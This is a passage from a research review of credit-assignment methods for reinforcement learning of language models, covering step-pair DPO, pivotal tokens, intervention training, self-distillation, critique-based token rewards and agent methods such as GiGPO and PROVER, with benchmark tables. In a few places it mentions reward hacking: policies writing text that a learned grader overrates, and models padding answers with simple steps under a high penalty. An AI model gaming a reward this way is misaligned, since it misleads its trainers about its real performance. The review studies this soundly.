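where $\hat r$ is a step's implicit reward and $V$ is the PRM's score after it. The margin follows from the token-level reading of DPO, in which an ideal log-ratio contains the change in value. In practice it means that the model has to separate two steps further if one is much better. With $\gamma = 1$ and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the initial weight on the pair rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

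On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.0% before training, 64.4% after fine-tuning on solutions the PRM had picked, and 68.2% after ordinary DPO on whole solutions. Training on step pairs without a margin raised the score to 69.6%, and adding the margin raised it to 71.0%. The margin therefore led to seven more problems solved on this test, and twelve more with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the total gain came from training on whole solutions selected by a PRM. Yi and colleagues also applied SPPD to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and raised its score from 72.8% to 75.0%. Even before SPPD, that model scored above the 70.8% that Step-DPO reached on the full MATH test with a model ten times as large.

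Yi and colleagues describe two earlier tree methods that got their preferences in other ways. CPO takes them from a search the model runs by following prompts, and TPO learns from a ranked list of solutions instead of pairs.

### Single decisive tokens

Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was trained on preference pairs that compare single tokens. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) call a token pivotal if it sharply changes the chance of success. To find such tokens, they use rollouts to estimate that chance at both ends of a solution. If the two values differ by more than a threshold, they split the text in two and repeat the test on each part until single tokens remain. Each preference pair uses the text before a pivotal token as the prompt and compares one token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it. They use only problems that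 the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in easier or harder ones.

The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If a good plan raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8 and a later mistake lowers it back to 0.5, the chance is the same at both ends of the segment, so the search stops.

Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, Phi-4 could solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but Phi-4 was more reliable with the first, so training on the pair teaches it to cross-multiply. Like other values estimated from rollouts, this measure can also favour a lucky shortcut.

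Phi-4 had one round of DPO on about 250,000 pairs, mostly pivotal tokens, and a second on about 850,000 pairs of whole answers that GPT-4o had judged for accuracy, style and detail:

| Training | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) | ArenaHard (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.1 | 47.3 | 56.7 |
| Pivotal tokens | 80.5 | 53.6 | 66.5 |
| Whole answers | 77.6 | 52.4 | 69.8 |
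| Both | 80.4 | 56.1 | 75.4 |

Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from the pivotal-token pairs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the compared text's length, because the token pairs are based on checked answers and the whole-answer pairs are based on a judge's opinion.

The methods would treat the failed average-speed solution quite differently. The table gives the coefficients at the start of training, without the factor $\beta$. It assumes a restart after step 2 for Step-Controlled DPO, and perfect scores and separately worded solutions for Full-Step-DPO.

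| Step | True advantage | Step-DPO | Step-Controlled DPO | Full-Step-DPO | Pivotal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 2. Chooses the plan | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.5 on one token |
| 3. 30/15 = 3 hours (the mistake) | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.11 | −0.5 on the digit |
| 4. 150 km and 5 hours | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 5. 150/5 = 30 km/h | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.11 | 0 |

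### Where step pairs run out

Step-DPO depends on finding the first error in a failed solution. Some failed solutions contain no false statement but follow an approach that never reaches the answer. In long reasoning, a model may also try a wrong idea, notice the problem and abandon it, so the first false statement may not be why the solution failed. On hard competition problems, even GPT-4o often failed to locate the first error. The model being trained must also sometimes succeed when it continues from the steps before the error, or there is no correct step to use as the preferred one.

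A chosen step may not actually be better than the rejected one, because one successful continuation is enough to select it, even if most others from the same point would fail. If the model had replaced step 3 by averaging the two speeds, only the extra check by a person or GPT-4 would have kept that step out of the data. The loss also never covers text after a mistake, so Step-DPO can make the wrong division rarer without teaching the model to detect it once it has occurred.

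Training on very similar pairs also risks likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues produced it with a single-word pair, and pairs of pivotal tokens have the same form.

The pairs also go out of date, because they record the errors of the model that wrote them, and after a few hundred updates the model may make different ones. Yi and colleagues sampled new trees from their improved model and repeated the training, which raised its MATH-500 score from 71.0% to 72.2%, a gain of six problems. They did not update the PRM, and they warn that it could become ineffective as the model changes.

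### Step pairs or online reinforcement learning?

PPO and GRPO avoid stale data by sampling new solutions throughout training. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) gives this as its reason for choosing GRPO over DPO in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong but can be reached in many ways, so the model has to keep exploring.

Yi and colleagues claim that training on offline step pairs is equivalent to an online policy gradient. In their proof, they define a solution's reward as its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one. That ratio converts an average over new samples into one over old samples, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is right. The proof therefore doesn't show that old data can replace new data.

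*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) repeats Step-DPO in rounds and compares it with GRPO on the same problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It describes GRPO as less efficient and iterative Step-DPO as easier to implement and control. But the GRPO baseline is a single policy trained without the step descriptions that the paper's multi-level model uses, so the two differ in model structure as well as training method.

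## Can written corrections teach more than scores?

When training lowers the probability of a wrong step, the lost probability goes to whatever else the model might have written there, right or wrong. This works well enough in the average-speed problem, because the most likely alternative to "3 hours" is "2 hours". On a hard problem, all the likely alternatives may also be wrong, and then even penalizing the exact step where the error occurred does not lead to a solution. A reference solution, an error message or a written critique can indicate what the model should have written instead, which a penalty does not.

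### Rewriting the first wrong step

In *InT* (short for intervention training), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a model correct its own failed solutions. After a failed attempt, the model reads the problem, the attempt and a reference solution, checks the attempt step by step and picks out the first error. It then writes a single step, called an intervention, to replace the faulty one. An intervention is usually under 200 tokens, whereas a whole solution averages nearly 7,000. The researchers discard interventions that contain the final answer. They also let the model continue 32 times from each intervention and keep it only if at least one continuation succeeds. They then fine-tune the model to imitate the text before the error followed by the intervention, and finally train it with ordinary GRPO on final answers.

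For the average-speed problem, the model would imitate the list of data, the plan and "30/15 = 2 hours", and the training text would stop there. This raises the probability of the good plan, which Step-DPO does not do. The mistake does not appear in the text, so it becomes less likely only because the right digit becomes more likely.

In more than 60% of the failed solutions that Yang and colleagues examined, the first error came after the 50th step, so outcome reward would have penalised dozens of correct steps along with the mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than a human, located these errors, and the paper elsewhere gives the figure as over 70%.

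To test the replacements, the researchers took 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model then made 32 new attempts from each of several starting points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Just before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Just after the error | 29 | 0.07% |
| After a replacement written without a reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
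| After a replacement written with a reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| After a replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model with a reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

The model did about equally badly just before and just after the error. The faulty steps therefore had an advantage of almost zero by VinePPO's measure, so rollouts could not have located them. The replacement raised the success rate about twentyfold. Part of that increase may come from hints that the replacement carries over from the reference solution, since InT removes only those that give away the final answer.

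The results depend heavily on which text the model imitates. Of 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once when it had imitated the replacement and the text before it, 162 when it had imitated only the replacement, and 111 when it had imitated both plus a successful continuation. Yang and colleagues suspect that imitating the continuation narrows what the model later explores.

After reinforcement learning, the results on four sets of olympiad-level and other competition problems were as follows. Two of the tests count a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

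| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions first | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| Imitating the model's own full rewrites first | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| InT first | 25.6% | 34.9% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning alone accounts for almost 12 of them. The test used only 40 problems, so InT's remaining lead amounts to less than one problem. The benchmark's other 360 problems went into the pool of possible training problems. InT's average lead of 3 points is better evidence. (The published averages show a lead of 5.5 points because they include the reward on training problems.) Imitating reference solutions made the model worse than it was before training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the solutions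 being text the model was very unlikely to produce.

If the model marks the error too late, it learns to imitate the real mistake as part of the "correct" beginning. The filter prevents this only when all 32 continuations fail. InT also depends heavily on reference solutions. Where none existed, the researchers had Gemini write one, so some of the extra information came from a stronger model.

### Scoring the old attempt with feedback in view

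Self-distillation uses written feedback without generating a correction. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, both are the same model with different prompts. The student writes an attempt from the question $x$ alone. The teacher's prompt also contains feedback $f$, such as an error message from running the code or a correct solution from another of the student's attempts. The teacher generates nothing and only computes how probable each token of the old attempt is given the feedback. Each token's advantage is

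$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t|x,f,y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}).$$

An idealised case shows why this difference could measure credit. Suppose the feedback were simply the fact that the attempt will end in the right answer, and that the model used this fact perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the advantage would then be

$$A_t = \log \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)},$$

where $V$ is the chance of success. In the failed average-speed solution, the good plan would get log(0.8/0.5) = +0.47, the mistake log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, and the correct addition in step 4 zero.

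The teacher also shows the student what to write instead. If the student writes "3" one time in eight and "2" otherwise, as assumed earlier, the ideal teacher gives "3" a probability of 1.6% and "2" a probability of 98.4%. The method, called SDPO, compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it pushes the student specifically towards "2".

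The wrong final answer would get an infinite penalty, because the ideal teacher gives it zero probability. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that such log-ratios have no uniform bound. Hübotter and colleagues use a bounded measure of the difference between teacher and student to keep training stable.

Their small example with real feedback looks much like the ideal. Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities changed at only a few tokens, mainly where the code set the end of the range.

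SDPO needs one extra pass over each attempt, which takes much less time than writing new ones. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the advantages over each attempt, so some of the gain came from richer feedback rather than from locating errors. In a shorter comparison, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

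Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may learn nothing from uninformative or misleading feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably because a weak model makes poor use of what it reads. When a mathematics problem has only an automatic check of the answer, SDPO's teacher gets no useful information unless some attempt succeeds. Error messages can help even when every attempt fails, and SDPO solved some programming problems that the model had never solved before.

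### Does the penalty fall on the error?

A real teacher that reads a reference solution may not react to the student's mistake. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, using wrong solutions in which language models had marked the faulty sentences. They measured how much the teacher's extra context changed the probability of the student's tokens just after the first error. The table gives this change in standard deviations for Qwen3-1.7B, relative to sound passages in the same solution. A useful teacher should produce clearly negative numbers.

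| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes a search, in which someone compares the attempt with the reference until they find the discrepancy. Computing the probabilities of existing tokens does not make a model do this. The "3 hours" error may be easy to find, because a reference solution would probably contain the same division with a different result. A long attempt that takes a different route from the reference has no such matching step.

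Their remedy is to have a model write a critique that quotes the faulty sentence and explains what is wrong with it, then add that critique to the teacher's prompt. For the average-speed solution, the critique might quote "30/15 = 3 hours" and add that 15 goes into 30 twice. The quote mostly determined where the teacher's probabilities changed, and the explanation mostly determined whether the probability of the wrong text fell.

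Many critiques miss the error. GPT-5.2 quoted text within five sentences of a marked error in 57–67% of the wrong solutions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18–21%. Writing critiques added 6% to training time when the student was the critic and about a fifth when the critic was an external model. Every critic saw the reference solution, so the results do not show what happens without one. Training on these signals beat GRPO, but only in a small experiment with 320 logic puzzles.

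Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, also found that models are better at using a reference solution to solve a problem than at using it to diagnose an error. On a set of hard problems, none of Qwen3-8B's attempts succeeded without a reference solution, while 59% succeeded with one. Even with the reference, Qwen3 models of three sizes recognised only 13–26% of the partial solutions that contained an error. This is also a concern for InT, which relies on a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error, although its filter removes many bad corrections.

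In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), the teacher lowered the average probability of the student's tokens in both right and wrong solutions, and did not reliably rank the right ones higher.

Training can also use a revised answer instead of scoring the original. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model reads a critique of its first attempt and writes a second, and training makes it more likely to give the improved answer the first time.

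### Gains that did not carry over

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found that SDPO's programming results came from a test on the training problems, with half of each problem's test cases held back during training. They separated the problems and measured the change in accuracy on unseen ones:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
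| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

They also prove that self-distillation would push the policy in the same direction as the policy gradient if the teacher were the ideal policy under the shared objective. In practice, SDPO's update for Qwen3-8B pointed slightly away from the direction that improves accuracy on unseen problems, with a cosine similarity of −0.17, compared with +0.12 for GRPO. SDPO's problem is bias rather than noise, since its updates varied far less from run to run than GRPO's.

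A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), shows the teacher a reference solution to a mathematics problem, but its gains came largely from the student learning to reason longer. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or skip that stage, and OPSD's teacher reasoned at length. On three competition tests, a Qwen3-8B student that skipped the stage improved from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the right reference solution, to 33.2% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when the teacher saw no solution. Qiu and Agarwal independently reached the same conclusion about the source of the gains.

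Showing the teacher a full solution can even damage a model that already reasons well. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the solutions to problems and had it write them out. Its average response length fell from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and its uses of words like "wait" or "perhaps" fell from 183 to 9. SDPO trained the student towards this confident style, even though the student has no solution to rely on. SDPO lowered the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 by roughly 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

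Critiques may avoid this side effect. In Maniparambil and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles, when the prompt contained a critique, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the teacher's top prediction at 24% of the tokens examined after an error, compared with 5% when the prompt contained the reference solution.

### A stronger model as the teacher

A stronger model can take the teacher's place without being shown a correct solution. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and each token's advantage is its log-probability under the stronger model minus its log-probability under the student. A model that divides reliably gives "3" almost no probability after "30/15 =", so it does not have to search for the error.

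Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes how the company used this method to match the reasoning scores of reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost, replicating a result from the Qwen3 team. Fu, Huang and colleagues list the Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 reports among those describing on-policy distillation or close variants. The method needs no reference solution or answer check, but it does need a better model with the same vocabulary, so developers trying to surpass the best existing models cannot use it.

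Without a check of the answer, the student can learn the teacher's mistakes. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, success also depends on the two models reasoning in compatible ways and on the teacher having abilities that the student has not already encountered in training, so a teacher's higher score is not enough by itself.

Scoring each token only by the probability the teacher gives it also ignores how the token affects what follows. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) constructs a two-step problem in which such training settles on an average reward of 1/3, while an update that accounts for the whole sequence reaches 2/5.

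### Critiques turned into token rewards

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use a large language model as a step grader but keep only part of what it writes. The grader, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads a solution and lists the wrong steps. It does this four times, and in one version a step counts as wrong if at least two of the critiques list it. Each token then gets the reward

$$R_t = 2\,r - e_t,$$

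where $r$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, and $e_t$ is 1 for tokens in a wrong step and 0 elsewhere. CAPO subtracts the average over all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains one flawless solution to the average-speed problem and the failed one, each with five steps of equal length. The mistake gets an advantage of −1.67, the other steps of the failed solution get −0.79, and the steps of the flawless one get +0.97. CAPO therefore penalises the mistake most but still penalises the good plan. It also discards the grader's explanation, so the model does not learn from it that the result should have been 2.

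Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% on four mathematics tests with CAPO and 31.2% with GRPO. About half of that lead comes from solving roughly two more AIME problems. When a large language model judged only whole answers, the average was 31.1%, which suggests that the gain came from marking the steps and not just from access to a larger model.

CAPO needs no reference solution, but it has to critique every attempt several times using a model about ten times the size of the policy. Voting among the critiques reduces the risk of penalising a sound step by mistake. Requiring all four critiques to agree makes these false alarms rarer but misses more errors.

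The size of the penalty also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 30.2% on three mathematics tests with a penalty of 1 and 26.2% with a penalty of 5, calculated from the individual scores. Xie and colleagues observed that when the penalty is too high, models write long series of simple, correct steps and reach the right answer less often.

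## Does finer credit still pay in large training runs and long agent tasks?

*DeepSeek-R1* reports large gains on AIME problems from training without a critic, a step grader or restarts. The training used GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same credit, even though solutions could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Finer credit therefore has to improve on a simple method that already works at large scale.

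### Why DeepSeek-AI gave up grading steps

DeepSeek-AI's 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO, found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on GSM8K and MATH when training graded its steps than when it graded only whole solutions. But both kinds of grade came from a learned reward model, so the comparison did not include the automatic answer check that DeepSeek-AI later relied on.

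DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned grader also risks reward hacking and needs retraining, which takes compute and complicates the whole training process.

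These objections apply only to learned graders. VinePPO assigns finer credit without one, so its main obstacle is the compute it needs. Testing whether finer credit would have added to DeepSeek-AI's gains would take a second training run of the same size.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends process reward models for multi-step reasoning and says outcome reward models are easier to hack. The disagreement is partly about terms, because the guide compares two kinds of learned reward model. DeepSeek-AI used neither for reasoning. It used automatic answer checks, whose results a policy cannot change by writing persuasive text.

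*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, finds that most published training methods for language models still compute advantages from complete trajectories and give every token the same signal. Exceptions among large developers include ByteDance, whose VAPO relies on a critic, and the laboratories that use on-policy distillation.

### Why one score per solution can be enough

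The answer depends partly on the number of samples. DeepSeek-AI's run had 10,400 updates, each using 512 solutions (16 for each of 32 problems), for a total of about 5.3 million. In the earlier example with 30,000 two-way choices, it took about 30,000 samples for the signal to match the noise. The run produced that many in 60 updates.

The answer check matters just as much, because more samples do not remove bias in the reward. A large run therefore benefits from a reward that is crude but nearly always right. With a learned grader, a run that samples millions of solutions has many chances to produce text that the grader overrates.

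The starting model could also already solve some problems, with 15.6% accuracy on AIME. If it solved every problem at that rate, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, giving GRPO successes to compare with failures. Actual success rates vary by problem, and on the hardest ones most groups would still contain only failures.

During training, the model also learned to check its work and try other approaches. Locating each mistake therefore matters less, because a mistake that the model usually corrects has little effect on the outcome.

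Finer credit may even harm a long training run. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that the instability it introduces may outweigh its benefits over long training. Most comparisons are too short to test this; PRIME's main comparison, for example, covered 240 updates. A method that learns faster over a few hundred updates may eventually reach the same accuracy as uniform credit, or a lower one.

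### Do the gains survive equal compute?

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can either sample many solutions and score them crudely, or sample fewer and work out the credit more precisely. Zhang, in the survey of credit assignment, finds no paper that answers systematically which is better. Zhang also checked what 42 papers on credit assignment methods report:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
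|---|---|
| A comparison with whole-trajectory credit | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget on both sides | 19 |
| The extra cost as a direct figure | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers, which are not a random sample, compare their method with uniform credit. Fewer than half fully equalise the conditions, and another 21 do so in part. Some of the published gains may therefore come from extra computation, though a missing control doesn't mean that a method fails.

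Repeating training runs matters more when gains are small, but only one of the 15 papers on reasoning did so. Seven of the 42 papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures how much one trained model's score varies but not how much results vary between training runs. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide to training on one or a few GPUs, mentions a ranking from 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

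Some newer papers include stricter controls. *ProbePO* (2026) introduces a method that restarts from only a few points in a solution, chosen without using the reward. It moves credit between segments but keeps each solution's average advantage per token at the GRPO value. The method beat GRPO across three models and six benchmarks, and it was still more accurate when both had the same training time. It also beat VinePPO on all six benchmarks in 76% less time.

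Finer credit can lose much of its lead when the baseline is stronger. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that uses the model's internal computation to distribute credit. Enlarging GRPO's batches from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8 samples raised one of its average scores from 57.5 to 60.2. The finer method scored 61.7, so its lead fell from 4.2 points to 1.5. On problems like those in training, its lead at the end of training fell less, from 7.6 points to 5.2. The larger GRPO setting had only one training run, so both remaining gaps are imprecise.

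Zhang conjectures that short reasoning tasks benefit more from extra samples and long agent tasks more from finer credit. This is plausible because one score must cover more decisions in a long task. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly a hundredfold for 100 turns, but says elsewhere in the survey that no universal rule links the variance to length. The second statement is safer because the variance also depends on how the actions are related and on what baseline the method subtracts.

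### What changes when a model uses tools

An agent is a model that acts over several turns, for instance by searching the web, running code or clicking through a shop, and receives a response from its environment after each turn. Tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, usually take 5 to 20 turns. Zhang gives 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens for SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software projects.

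A mathematical solution changes only when the model writes another token. An agent's next state also depends on the environment, so the advantage has to average over the possible responses:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t] - V(s_t).$$

Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of success and sends a good search query. In 90% of cases the results raise the chance to 0.8, and in 10% the server times out and the chance falls to 0.3. The average chance after the query is 0.75, so the query has an advantage of +0.15. But in an attempt where the server times out, the chance falls by 0.3, and a method that uses only that attempt will penalize the query for the server's failure.

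Restarts are also harder, because one has to restore the files, browser session or database as well as the text. This can take seconds to minutes each time, and some actions, such as posting a message on the web, may be impossible to undo. Grading single steps doesn't avoid the problem, because a grader often can't tell whether a search query was good before seeing what it returns.

In long tasks, uniform credit can also teach agents to repeat themselves, because a useless repetition in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the action that solved the task. Zhang cites a study in which agents that got one reward per attempt settled into repeating the same safe actions.

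### When the same records fit opposite credit

Part of an agent's environment is usually hidden. Zhang uses a small example to show that the record of what the agent saw, did and earned may then not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. A hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The visible text is always the same, the agent takes action 0 when $Z$ is 0 and action 1 when $Z$ is 1, and every attempt succeeds. Zhang specifies only the resulting average effects, and the table gives one way to produce them:

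| Hidden $Z$ | Action taken | Reward | Other action's reward, world A | Other action's reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time, so choosing action 1 raises the average reward by 1/2. In world B it is the other way round, so choosing action 1 lowers the average by 1/2. The records are identical in both worlds, so collecting more of them can't show which action is better. Restoring the hidden state and trying the other action would show this.

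The example applies only when an agent's choice depends on something missing from the record, so it does not make GRPO's update wrong. A policy that draws its action at random, using only the recorded text, cannot match its choice to $Z$, and comparing many of its own attempts gives the right credit on average. The problem arises with logs of people or other systems that had information the log omits, and when a language model predicts from a single attempt what would have happened under a different action.

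### Comparing actions taken on the same page

ArCHer, from 2024, was one of the first methods to treat turns separately. According to Zhang, it trains a critic on stored attempts to predict the value of whole turns, then uses those values as rewards for the tokens within each turn. In its developers' tests, ArCHer learned effective behaviour over several turns, while ordinary PPO with one reward per attempt did not.

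Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, do without a critic. Their method, GiGPO, makes use of the fact that agents attempting the same task often arrive at the same web page or room, sometimes more than once in one attempt. It collects all the actions taken from such a state and compares what followed. Each action gets the discounted return

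$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The action's step advantage $A^S$ is its return minus the average return of all actions from that state. GiGPO can also divide by the standard deviation. As *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO in its experiments, writes it, the total is

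$$A = A^E + \omega A^S,$$

where $A^E$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole attempt and $\omega$ sets the weight of the step comparison.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" and fails. Suppose the successful attempt takes four turns and $\gamma$ is 0.95:

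| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Opens the second item (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.26 |
| Goes to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The actions are ranked correctly, but the wrong click still gets a clearly positive advantage because the agent recovered from it two turns later. Its advantage is lower than the correct click's only because of the discount. "Next page" receives the full penalty for the failed attempt, even if the real mistake came later. The page is also not quite the same state on the second visit, because the agent has by then read about the second item.

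GiGPO needs no extra rollouts, and its step-level comparison adds less than 0.002% to training time. When a state occurs only once, its step advantage is zero and only the GRPO part of the advantage remains. The method should therefore help most in small, repetitive environments and least in open-ended tasks where every attempt passes through different states.

### Judging actions with the outcome in view

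If an attempt succeeded, one can ask which of its actions look more likely once the outcome is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build a method called HCAPO on this idea. In theory, an action's credit is its return multiplied by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $h$ is the probability of the action given the final state. If $h$ were exact and the final state showed only that the attempt had succeeded, this would be the same ratio of success chances, after the action and before it, whose logarithm self-distillation uses in the ideal case.

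HCAPO estimates the ratio by adding the successful final state to the prompt and having the model score the actions it took. This scoring takes one pass over the text and about 8.3% of training time. HCAPO then divides each action's hindsight score by the average hindsight score of all actions in the same attempt, rather than by the action's ordinary probability.

That substitution can reverse the credit. Suppose an attempt has two actions. A routine click has a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, so its true ratio is 1. An unusual query rises from 0.1 to 0.3 once the outcome is known, so its true ratio is 3. HCAPO divides each action's hindsight score by the average, 0.6, which gives the click 1.5 and the query 0.5. It therefore gives more credit to predictable actions, whether or not they contributed to the outcome. *GraphHCA* (2026), a later hindsight method, also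 identifies estimating $h$ as the practical difficulty.

HCAPO adds its signal to the GRPO advantage and ignores negative signals in successful attempts, which limits the damage. In a failed attempt every return is zero, so the ratio has no effect and the method cannot identify which turn caused the failure.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models and compared their success rates with figures from earlier papers:

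| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

Both finer-credit methods, HCAPO and GiGPO, beat GRPO by 7 to 14 points, much more than most of the gains in mathematics. These results are averages over three random seeds, so the gains are unlikely to be luck. The two methods score too closely on ALFWorld to rank. HCAPO's agents also needed fewer turns in WebShop, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

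### Testing the turns that seemed to matter

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, introduce PROVER, which combines a language model judge with restarts in the real environment. It uses groups of attempts in which some, but fewer than half, succeed. The judge reads one successful attempt, searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties, and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. PROVER then restores the environment to just before and just after those turns and runs the policy eight times from each point. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the difference becomes a bonus for the tokens in those turns.

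The judge only chooses which turns to check, so its mistakes waste rollouts but do not directly set the reward. The rule is still biased because it keeps positive differences and drops negative ones. If the chosen turns had no effect and the policy succeeded half the time from both points, they would still get a bonus by chance 40% of the time. The average bonus would be about 0.1, compared with a GRPO advantage of at least 0.5 for the successful attempt.

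Jung and colleagues gave one version of GRPO as many additional rollouts as PROVER used, which makes this one of the more informative comparisons. The table gives average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra rollouts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| Credit directly from a judge | 54.3 | 62.3 |
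| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The extra rollouts did not improve GRPO's results, so PROVER's lead of 4 to 5 points does not come from sampling more. The lead depends on choosing the turns well. With randomly chosen turns and the same restarts, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7, no better than GRPO.

On ALFWorld, GiGPO's advantage over GRPO fell from 13 points to 3. GRPO alone brought Qwen3.5-4B to 93.8%, compared with 77.6% for the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B in the previous table, so GiGPO had little room to improve on it. On WebShop, GiGPO finished 5 points behind GRPO. The two studies differ in more than the model, but the results suggest that gains on these benchmarks do not necessarily carry over to stronger starting models.

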